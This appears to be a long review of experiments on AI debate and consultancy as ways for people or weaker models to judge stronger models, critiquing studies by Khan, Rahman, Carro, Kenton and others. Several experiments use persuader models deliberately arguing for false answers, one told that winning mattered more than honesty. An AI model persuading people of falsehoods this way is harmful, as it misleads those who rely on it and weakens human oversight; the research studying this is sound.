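People, like the model judges, were more accurate with the strongest debater. But their accuracy was very similar with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, although those debaters' ratings were 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models would rank the debaters differently and are persuaded by different things. The result supports an upward trend in people's accuracy but doesn't show how steep it is, because there were only three persuaders and the strongest was tested on different questions.

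In Khan and colleagues' earlier trial batches, human accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%, while the persuaders ranged from GPT-4 with no optimisation to GPT-4-Turbo with various combinations of best-of-N and critique. This suggests that accuracy changes only slightly as persuaders improve, at least among strong debaters. However, Khan and colleagues also changed the prompts, word limits and questions from batch to batch, which could have hidden a modest effect of persuasiveness.

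For consultancy, they report that the two weaker models were much less persuasive to people than GPT-4-Turbo. Their evidence is that human accuracy differed less between right and wrong consultants when these models were the consultants. In the notation above, accuracy is a with right consultants and 1 − b with wrong ones, so the difference is a + b − 1, which depends only on the win rate. The smaller difference means that people agreed less often with the weaker consultants, but we can't tell from it whether people were more accurate with them.

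Michael and colleagues provide better evidence on this, because their human judges faced both GPT-4 and human persuaders. Judges were 6 points less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants, but 6 points more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters.

Judges also rated the human debaters higher than GPT-4 for engaging with their opponents' arguments (2.5 to 1.6 on a five-point scale) and for providing evidence (2.5 to 2.2). These results match both trends that Khan and colleagues found with model judges. But neither 6-point difference was statistically significant, and human and AI persuaders also differ in ways other than skill.

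### How far the result extends

The title *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* generalizes a result from one dataset. Soon after the paper appeared, readers in an online discussion objected that its abstract also claimed too much. The abstract made clear that the persuaders had information the judges lacked, but not that the results came from a single dataset or that the judges were otherwise similar to the persuaders in ability. This similarity matters because a future AI system might reason better than its judge, and being unable to follow an argument is a different problem from not having seen the evidence. One reader suggested changing "leads" to "led" in the title, since people who read only the title might conclude that more persuasive AI is generally good.

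Khan and colleagues agreed that the abstract needed qualifying. They said that they had tested the relation between persuasiveness and accuracy only on QuALITY, and that they wanted others to try it elsewhere. The abstract in the published conference version still does not name the task. In the last revision of the preprint, from July 2024, they kept the title but named QuALITY in the abstract and added that the judges were "otherwise as capable" as the persuaders.

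Khan and colleagues report results in an appendix that give reason for caution. Before choosing to use stories hidden from the judge, they had GPT-4 debate and judge questions from ten public benchmarks, with no information kept from the judge. Debate gave lower accuracy than simply asking the model, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Debates between GPT-4 debaters did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge, either. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to argue well.

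These tests examined whether debate helps at all and did not measure how accuracy changes with debater skill, but they are relevant to the gap between right and wrong answers. On questions with a clear factual or mathematical answer, models defending a wrong answer often conceded or pointed out the errors in their own case. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because a long story contains passages that make a wrong answer look plausible, which gives both sides something to argue. On other tasks, a debater might produce a wide gap today only because it concedes, and the gap could narrow if it later learns to argue its case.

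Later studies with model judges have reproduced the rise in accuracy under debate more consistently than the fall under consultancy. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that accuracy rose with stronger debaters, but by less. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), accuracy was 4 points higher with debaters trained to win, but about the same with trained consultants as with less trained ones. By the consultancy formula, accuracy stays the same when the judge's rates of accepting right and wrong answers rise equally, so a more persuasive consultant need not make its judge less accurate.

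## Who judges better on disputed claims about health and climate?

Judges often already have opinions about public controversies, whereas they usually have none about a story they have not read. A persuader defending a falsehood on these topics can also cite websites that support it. Rahman and colleagues studied such disputes, mainly using claims about COVID-19. Their judges were people, ordinary language models, and models instructed to take on the background and beliefs of a particular person (a persona). Rahman and colleagues found that the models with personas were the most accurate after debates, and concluded that such judges oversee AI more reliably than people do.

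The study has two versions. In the first, from June 2025, people judged only COVID-19 claims, while models also judged climate claims. In the final version, presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year, people judged both topics. Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate was probably smaller. The main accuracy figures for COVID-19 are the same in both versions.

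### Claims, sources and judges

The 121 COVID-19 claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset of claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, screened the claims for six properties, including whether a false version would sound as plausible as a true one and whether people's existing beliefs might affect their answers. The researchers then chose the final set by hand. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Another is that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. Someone's general opinion of masks or vaccines may influence their answer to the first claim but gives them little guidance on the second.

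GPT-4o was also the persuader. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions after each. The consultant was told that winning mattered more than absolute honesty.

The persuaders could cite web pages from a pool that contained both accurate sources and misinformation. Rahman and colleagues collected these pages through Google searches and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts in the search results to provide enough text to cite. Unlike a verified quotation in Khan and colleagues' experiment, a citation could lead to an unreliable website. The judges could not consult the sources, so they had to decide from the arguments alone whether to believe a citation.

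To find human judges, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific. They chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, defined as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. All 68 took part in the consultancies. For the later debates, the researchers kept 51 of them, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Each protocol produced 448 usable sessions.

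This order of events weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. The debate judges had already practised the task, and the researchers had removed the less thoughtful participants. Accuracy before the arguments was similar, at 63.2% for debate and 61.4% for consultancy, so the debate judges did not know much more about COVID-19. But the selection may have favoured people who weighed arguments more carefully, which would exaggerate the advantage of debate.

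### How people's answers changed

Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The table breaks these results down by the judges' prior beliefs. The last two columns are calculated from Rahman and colleagues' percentages and session counts.

| Judges and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
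|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 13% | 43% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 36% | 42% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17% | 46% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 25% | 49% |
| All, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 15% | 45% |
| All, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 31% | 46% |

Debate and consultancy were about equally good at correcting people's mistakes. Harmful reversals, in which people who were already right switched to the wrong answer, were half as common in debate, so having an opponent helped mainly by preventing them. Among mainstream judges, harmful reversals occurred in 8.6% of all debates and 22.9% of all consultancies, a statistically significant difference. Among sceptics, the overall pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

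According to the abstract, the improvement was greatest for mainstream judges, at up to 15.2 points. This figure is the gap between their final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. Debate made both groups 7 points more accurate than they were at the start. The gap is so large for mainstream judges because consultancy made them 7.5 points less accurate. It made sceptics 5 points more accurate, which left debate only 4.7 points ahead of consultancy for them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

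It is also uncertain whether prior beliefs changed the effect of the protocol. Rahman and colleagues tested this with a regression that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person. The odds ratio for the interaction between belief and protocol was 1.55 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74). The interval includes 1, which would mean that debate had the same advantage over consultancy in both groups. People also held their beliefs before the experiment, so any real difference between the groups might come from something else that distinguishes sceptics from other people.

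Sceptics were right about 60% of the time before hearing any arguments, only a few points less often than mainstream judges, which is surprising if one expects their beliefs to mislead them. Accepting the scientific consensus on vaccines evidently did not help people much with detailed claims about antibodies or the spread of droplets. The results are therefore weaker evidence on whether debate can overcome a strong false belief than the choice of judges might suggest.

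Judges' confidence in their first answer is a more direct measure of how firmly they held a view. Among judges who started with low confidence in a right answer, 12% abandoned it in debate and 41% in consultancy, compared with 13% and 27% of those who started with high confidence. In debate, only a third of the judges who were confident and wrong changed their answer, compared with 62% of those who were wrong but unsure. In consultancy, 42% of the confident and wrong judges changed their answer, but the difference from debate was not statistically significant.

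### The force of a wrong consultant

Judges in consultancy averaged 60% accuracy, but their accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the consultant defended the right or the wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues divided the sessions by whether the judge's first answer was right and whether the consultant defended the right answer.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
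|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When people began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, about half of them gave it up. With the rows combined, people accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But when the consultant was wrong, they were right in only 37% of sessions, well below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

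Judges switched answers in 133 of the 223 sessions (60%) in which the consultant disagreed with their first answer. This is evidence against Rahman and colleagues' suggestion that people often resist a consultant who disagrees with them.

Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than sceptics. When the consultant argued for a wrong answer, 61% of mainstream judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it, compared with 39% of sceptics. Sceptics accepted right answers almost as often as mainstream judges did (82% against 86%), so they were not simply dismissing whatever the AI argued. But they accepted wrong answers much less often (53% against 71%). These subgroups are small, and Rahman and colleagues did not establish why they differed.

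Human judges did far better in Michael and colleagues' experiment, answering correctly 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer. Several things could explain the drop to 37%. GPT-4o was newer and could draw on misinformation written to make a false claim convincing, whereas GPT-4 had to find support for a wrong answer in a text that contradicted it. Michael and colleagues' judges also had debating experience and regular feedback.

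GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. The most common was presenting conflicting evidence, which both models detected in about half of the consultancies and two thirds of the debates. Emotional appeals, such as attempts to build rapport or encourage empathy, were rare. Judges therefore needed a way to check whether the evidence was sound, and teaching them to distrust emotional language would have done little to protect them.

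Consultancy also made people's confidence less informative. Their Brier score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy but improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate. A judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20 points more confident on average, twice the increase after debate. People were overconfident after both protocols, whereas Khan and colleagues' trained judges had been underconfident in debate.

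### Ordinary model judges

Without personas, models and people were almost equally accurate after debates. GPT-4o scored 69.8%, people scored 70.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 70.7%. People did not have the 12-point lead they had over GPT-4-Turbo on Khan and colleagues' stories.

Qwen was 19 points less accurate in consultancy than in debate, which puts it at about 52%, or 8 points below people. This was the largest drop of any judge in the study, so GPT-4o's accuracy in consultancy without a persona must have been above 50.8%. Khan and colleagues had also found a wider gap between debate and consultancy for a model than for people.

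The debates may still have helped people more than models. People's scores rose by 7 points from a known starting level. Rahman and colleagues' main comparison between kinds of judge uses only final accuracy, and the models may have judged many of the claims correctly even before the debates. CheckCOVID appeared in 2023, and the scientific articles behind it are older, so GPT-4o's training data could have included both.

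An appendix to the first version compares model judges' accuracy with and without a persuader. Both GPT-4o and Qwen became more accurate with a consultant who defended the right answer and much less accurate with one who defended the wrong answer. Like people, they were vulnerable to one-sided arguments. GPT-4o's accuracy depended more on whether the consultant was a strong or a weak model, while Qwen was swayed about equally by both.

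Debate produced steadier results for both models. It sometimes raised Qwen's accuracy above its unaided level, particularly on climate claims. GPT-4o's accuracy depended more than Qwen's on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first. Running each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, averages out this effect, but there is no similar remedy for a consultant who argues for the wrong answer.

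The climate results need a different baseline from the COVID-19 results. Rahman and colleagues prepared 184 claims from the Climate-Fever dataset for the model judges, and about 80% of them were true. A judge that called every claim true would therefore score about 80%. That is higher than the best score of any judge on COVID-19, so high accuracy on the climate claims would not by itself indicate good judgement.

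### Are judges with personas more reliable than people?

For the persona experiment, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the profiles of their human participants. Each profile listed characteristics such as age, education, income, religion and political views, followed by the person's answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. The model then judged claims as if it were that person. The persuaders could see the profile and adapt their arguments to it in the public condition, but not in the private one.

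GPT-4o scored 78.5% after debates in the public condition and 77.3% in the private one, both significantly higher than people's 70.1%. The private condition is the fairer comparison because the persuaders had no information about the human judges either. Letting the persuaders see the persona added only 1.2 points, so the model's lead did not depend on it. The effect may have been small because both debaters could tailor their arguments, cancelling out any advantage, whereas a consultant has no opponent to offset its tailoring.

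Adding a persona raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.5 points even when the persuaders could not see the persona. The profiles probably didn't supply useful medical knowledge, since they described people who were right only about 62% of the time before hearing any arguments. Some of the 13 questions were also very close to the claims. One asked whether hydroxychloroquine was an effective treatment for COVID-19, and one claim was that the drug consistently helps hospitalized patients. A model that faithfully adopted a person's beliefs should therefore have started with that person's mistakes.

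The wording of the prompts may account for some of the gain. In consultancy, the standard prompt told the model it was an expert judge and should remain analytical and objective. The persona prompt replaced the expert role with the profile, but it also added rules about evidence, including that a cited point counted as verified only if it came with a web address, though the site itself could be unreliable. To isolate the effect of the persona, an experimenter would need to test GPT-4o with the same rules but no profile, and with profiles whose beliefs had been shuffled or removed.

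Alternatively, the persona may have led GPT-4o to rely less on the debaters' arguments and more on its prior knowledge. That knowledge alone cannot explain the difference between GPT-4o with and without a persona, because the underlying model was the same. Asking the persona judges for an answer before the debate, as Rahman and colleagues did with people, would show whether the arguments improved the judges' accuracy. The personas did not make GPT-4o a closer substitute for human judges in debate, because its verdicts matched people's no more often with personas than without.

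The claim of greater reliability also rests on GPT-4o judging arguments written by GPT-4o. The persuaders had web sources that the judge lacked, but no advantage in general ability or background knowledge. Someone overseeing a more capable system would not be so evenly matched. Qwen was closer to that position because it was far smaller than the persuader. Its accuracy after debates matched people's, and Rahman and colleagues did not test it with personas.

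## Does debate correct models as it corrects people?

Rahman and colleagues compared people and models mainly by their final scores. In an October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues measured how much debate changed the accuracy of each. Their earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), used only model judges and listed measuring the judges' prior beliefs as a next step.

### Topics and starting beliefs

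The 100 questions cover ten subtopics for each of ten scientific and technological developments, including 3D-printed organs, quantum computers and images of black holes. The persuader, Claude Opus 4.5, had the advantage of knowing more than most people and doing better than the judge models on general benchmarks. It had no hidden text to read.

Every topic has one true and one false general statement, and every subtopic has two specific statements, one fitting each. For supersonic aircraft, the false general statement is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. On the subtopic of American policy in the 1970s, the true answer is that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights, and the false answer is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Someone who believes the false general statement will tend to choose the false answer.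 Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no experts in the fields checked them.

Two copies of Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, writing their turns at the same time and using at most 100 words for each. Each had to argue from its general statement throughout, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have moved towards the same position. In the debate about American policy, one side pointed out that Concorde entered passenger service in 1976, and the other replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist.

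Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, dropping those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. (The group sizes in their results tables add up to 493.) Each person took part in one of five conditions:

- a consultancy
- a debate, then a question on the same subtopic
- a debate, then a question on a related subtopic
- a debate, then a discussion with other people
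- a debate, then a discussion with two models

Before reading anything, participants chose between the two general statements. This choice sorted them into judges who started with a true belief and judges who started with a false one. The two groups were usually about equal in size, and where they were not, the experimenters removed some responses at random. Participants then answered the specific question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

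The eight model judges were five proprietary models and three small open-weight ones. Most could already identify the true general statements, so Carro and colleagues tested the judges both with and without an assigned belief. All eight judged debates, but only Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies.

### The human gain and how firm it is

When the debate and the question were on the same subtopic, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant gain after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy corrected wrong answers about as often as debate did (16 of 39, against 19 of 54), but 18 of the 41 people who began with the right answer abandoned it after a consultancy, compared with 4 of 38 after a debate. As in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the opponent helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning right answers.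 People also became 16 points more confident after consultancy, although they were no more accurate.

The final scores are less decisive. After the arguments, 53 of 92 people were right in debate and 39 of 80 in consultancy, a difference of about 9 percentage points with a standard error near 8 (95% confidence interval about −6 to +24). The gain was 19 points larger in debate, with a standard error of about 9, but the debate group started 10 points lower, and comparing gains favours the group that starts lower.

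That group also began below the 50% expected from guessing, because people with a false general belief chose the right answer only 20% of the time. Accuracy would therefore have risen by 9 points even if everyone had guessed at random after the debate. The final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably above 50% (p ≈ 0.18). Still, the judges abandoned only about a tenth of their right answers, whereas random guessing would have made them abandon about half.

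Two more groups provide a better test. They also answered the same question before and after reading the debate, and then discussed it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 who went on to talk with other people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 who went on to talk with models. Neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three groups, however, right answers rose from 157 to 190 out of 324 (48.5% to 58.6%), a 10-point gain with a standard error of just under 3 points.

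Debate therefore did help people, but 10 points is a better estimate of the benefit than the abstract's 16, which comes from the group with the lowest starting accuracy. Even with the larger sample, it remains unproven that debate leads to higher final accuracy than consultancy, because only 80 people judged a consultancy.

It is also unclear whether the correction spread to related questions. People who read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question on another were right 58.4% of the time, with a confidence interval from 49% to 67%. The other group was right 57.6% of the time, and Carro and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the interval for the difference between the two groups extends about 14 points in each direction, so the results are also consistent with very little transfer.

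### Models without an assigned belief

The table shows how often judges changed their answers. The last two columns are calculated from the percentages and group sizes that Carro and colleagues report.

| Judge and protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate (three groups) | 48.5% | 58.6% | 16% | 35% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 44% | 41% |
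| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 10% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 14% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 1% | 43% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% | 43% |

The title of the study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, refers to how much judges improved through debate. All five proprietary models still had final scores at least 15 points above those of the most accurate human group, because they knew far more at the start.

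High starting accuracy also makes a gain harder to achieve. Let p be the judge's accuracy before the debate, h the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − ph

Accuracy does not change when p = c / (c + h). At the rates people showed in debate, this happens at about 69%. People who changed their minds at those rates but started at 85% would fall to about 77%, a larger drop than Claude Sonnet 4's. If GPT-4o had started at 48.5% and kept its own rates, it would have reached about 61%, slightly more than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 would have reached only 53%.

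This calculation is an illustration, not a prediction, because the rates would probably change with the starting point. Models' right answers often come from training, while many of people's right answers were guesses. The few questions a model gets wrong may be unusually hard or have a faulty answer key. Each model's correction rate is also based on only 14 to 30 wrong verdicts. Still, the calculation shows that a judge with a smaller gain is not necessarily worse at using a debate. Of the five proprietary models, only Claude Sonnet 4 corrected its mistakes clearly less often than people did.

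The changes for individual models are also uncertain. GPT-5.2's rise was barely significant (p = 0.044), as was Claude Sonnet 4's fall in consultancy (p = 0.041), and Claude Sonnet 4's fall in debate was not significant (p = 0.068). Each model judged every debate with the arguments in both orders, so about 200 verdicts cover only 100 questions. The prompts also differed, with an immediate answer required before the debate and step-by-step reasoning after it, so some of the change may come from the reasoning rather than the debaters.

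All three small models became less accurate after debates, though only one of the declines was significant. Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 74.4% to 62.8% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%. Much of this loss comes from a preference for the argument that came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A model that always chose the first argument would score 50% however well the debaters argued, so these declines are weak evidence of how persuasive the falsehoods were.

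### Models with an assigned belief

To create model judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a task. Each model judged the debates once with the true belief and once with the false one, which brought average starting accuracy close to 50%. The assigned beliefs shaped the models' first answers more strongly than people's own beliefs shaped theirs, with 87% of model answers matching the general belief, compared with 67% of human answers.

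| Judge | With the true belief | With the false belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| People (three groups) | 64.6% → 70.2% | 28.0% → 44.1% | 48.5% → 58.6% |

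Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10 points and GPT-4o gained 7. Both gains were significant, and both models finished slightly above people. The claim that weaker models do not correct their judgements is therefore too broad, even on the study's own measure. It best fits Claude Sonnet 4, which Carro and colleagues used for most of their further experiments.

For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, debate strengthened whatever belief the prompt had assigned, so their averages combine changes in opposite directions. When assigned the true belief, GPT-5.2 corrected nearly all of its mistakes. When assigned the false belief, it abandoned 28 of the 33 right answers it had given at first, and Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 23 of 26. People with a false belief abandoned 11 of 40.

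Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it was assigned the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it was assigned the false one, as one would expect if it often deferred to the consultant. With the true belief, it abandoned 22% of its right answers in consultancy but only 4% in debate, so having an opponent protected the model from harmful reversals, much as it protected people.

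Carro and colleagues told the models to respond authentically from an assigned perspective and to take it into account in their verdicts. The models were also told to ignore their general knowledge, but to change their answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept to a false assigned belief may therefore have simply been following instructions. People received no such instructions about their own beliefs.

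Research on false beliefs in models supports this reading. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared false facts written into a prompt with false facts a model had learned from thousands of synthetic documents. When a second model argued against the facts for four turns, models often gave up the prompted ones but kept most of the trained ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that an ordinary model goes along with a false fact in its prompt but usually names the prompt as the source. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" also appeared in its internal activations. Running the debate experiment with trained beliefs would show whether models can be argued out of a falsehood they treat as knowledge.

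For the three open-weight models, Carro and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They had each model answer questions as various personas, such as an astronomer or a person with a lifelong fear of flying, and compared its activations with those of the default assistant. The difference gives a direction v for each persona. While the model was judging, they replaced the activation h at eight neighbouring layers with

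h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v, and τ is a threshold. If the component is below τ, the formula raises it to τ, which keeps the model near the persona. Otherwise, h is unchanged. With this method alone, answers matched the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the system prompt. Combining the method with the prompt and a demographic profile raised the figure to 79%. Debate did not significantly improve any of the three models under any method. Under the combined method, Qwen's accuracy with the false belief fell from 31% to 4%.

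A model assigned a belief is also not a reliable substitute for a person who holds it. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people who had read online comments on three topics. The models changed their positions more often than the people they were imitating, but by smaller amounts.

### Why the models gained less

Carro and colleagues offer three explanations. One is the judge's prior knowledge. Debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, as it did for models that could not read the story in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The starting scores support this as a reason for small gains. They don't explain losses, since Claude Sonnet 4 started with 28 wrong verdicts, corrected 5 of them and abandoned 17 right ones. The assigned beliefs don't show whether prior knowledge is the reason either, because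 they lower a model's score without removing what it knows. Questions about events later than the models' training data would test this more directly.

The gap in ability between judge and persuader may also explain the results. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and the small models may be too weak to assess its arguments. But Carro and colleagues presume that the gap is largest for people, who did benefit. They call the interpretation tentative because they used a single persuader and never varied the gap for a given judge. Their judges also differ in training and in how much they know about the topics, so any pattern across them could have several causes.

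A third possible explanation is that the instructions conflict. A model cannot easily speak from a false belief and also weigh the evidence against it, so this conflict could plausibly explain how GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved with false beliefs. It cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma lost accuracy without an assigned belief. Rewording the prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation, since the debates already exist.

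### Panels of judges

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on overseeing more capable systems, Voudouris (2026) proposed juries of people as a partial remedy for judges' systematic errors, which debaters could exploit. Juries help when the jurors' errors are largely independent, but can amplify a bias that the jurors share.

Voting worked well for people. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants who had read the same debates into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were significant, but most of the improvement came from the debate and not from the vote. If three people are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

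p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 58.6%, this is about 63%, close to the observed result. Voting added about 4 points to a single person's result, and weighting by confidence changed the outcome in only two of the 72 groups.

For models, Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave the majority in each panel either the true or the false belief, always by a margin of one. After the debate, the vote was right in 53.8% of cases with three copies and 56.3% with seven, which is not a significant difference. The design made this result almost inevitable. Votes usually followed the majority's initial belief, as panels of three were right 95.5% of the time with a true majority and 12.1% with a false one, and a split of four to three leaves the same belief in the majority as a split of two to one. The experiment therefore shows that voting usually preserves an error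 given to most of a panel, but leaves open how larger panels perform when no error has been introduced.

Other work suggests that they would still gain little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

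k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine model judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. Kohli's figures for human annotators on three datasets were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points. Neither study tested judges of debates, but both point to shared errors as the reason extra model votes add so little.

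Discussion among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the majority. In panels of three, 25% of judges in the minority switched sides during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges and 5% of majority judges switched, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. However, Carro and colleagues counted the 4.1% of panels that reached no agreement as wrong, which could account for much of that fall.

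Wrong views seemed more persuasive than right ones in panels of three copies of one model. Minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the right answer 18% of the time, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for confidence and multiple tests. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and demographic profiles, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Diversity may be the reason, but those panels also included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which were better than Claude Sonnet 4 at overcoming a false belief on their own.

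A model may join the majority without finding its arguments convincing. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models by telling them that several other models all disagreed with their answer. On multiple-choice questions, the tested models abandoned a correct answer 22.8% of the time. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that models which yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), models yielded more often when the majority was labeled as AI assistants. They adopted a wrong majority answer 17.4% of the time with that label, and 13.3% of the time when the other participants had no label.

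*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats about logic puzzles with discussions among models. The models followed majorities more often, settled on an answer earlier and brought up less of the information that only one member had. But discussion did not make Carro and colleagues' human judges more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes and 62.2% of the time afterwards, while their confidence rose by 5 points.

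Mixed groups gained little more. Each consisted of one person and two models, one with the true belief and one with the false, and the person did not know what the other two were. The discussion raised people's accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two models took opposite sides, so the discussion was close to a second debate and gave the person no independent verdict to rely on. The models became more accurate after the original debate but lost most of that gain in the discussion. At the end, people who had started with a false belief were right 42% of the time, compared with 24% for models that had started with one.

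## How much depends on the task and on the judge's ability?

The experiments that cover the widest range of tasks used only language models as judges. They show where results change with the task and the judge's ability, but not how people would do on the same questions.

### From reading to mathematics, logic and images

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of debate, using 128 questions from each of nine datasets. The persuader was Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, the weakest.

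Three of the datasets were reading tasks in which only the persuader could see the text. They used the QuALITY stories, Wikipedia articles, and experts' explanations of the answers to very hard science questions. A tool marked genuine quotations, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. In five closed tasks, the judge and persuader had the same information. These tasks covered exam questions, common misconceptions, the hard science questions without the explanations, deductions from stated premises, and school mathematics problems. The two candidate answers to each mathematics problem were short Python programs, the study's only test of coding. The ninth dataset had college-level questions about images.

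Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time, so a more demanding test is whether debate improves on the judge's unaided accuracy. The table shows this comparison, with Kenton and colleagues' p-values. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process images.

| Judge | Reading tasks (text hidden from judge) | Closed tasks | Image questions |
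|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemma 7B | No improvement | Debate worse | – |

Debate clearly helped only when the judge lacked the text, and even then every judge did better when given the text instead. On closed tasks, the single favourable result is weak evidence, because with four judges, one p-value of 0.037 is not very surprising. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself on these tasks, so the debaters knew nothing it did not. Gemma 7B had much to learn from the debaters but was probably too weak to follow their arguments.

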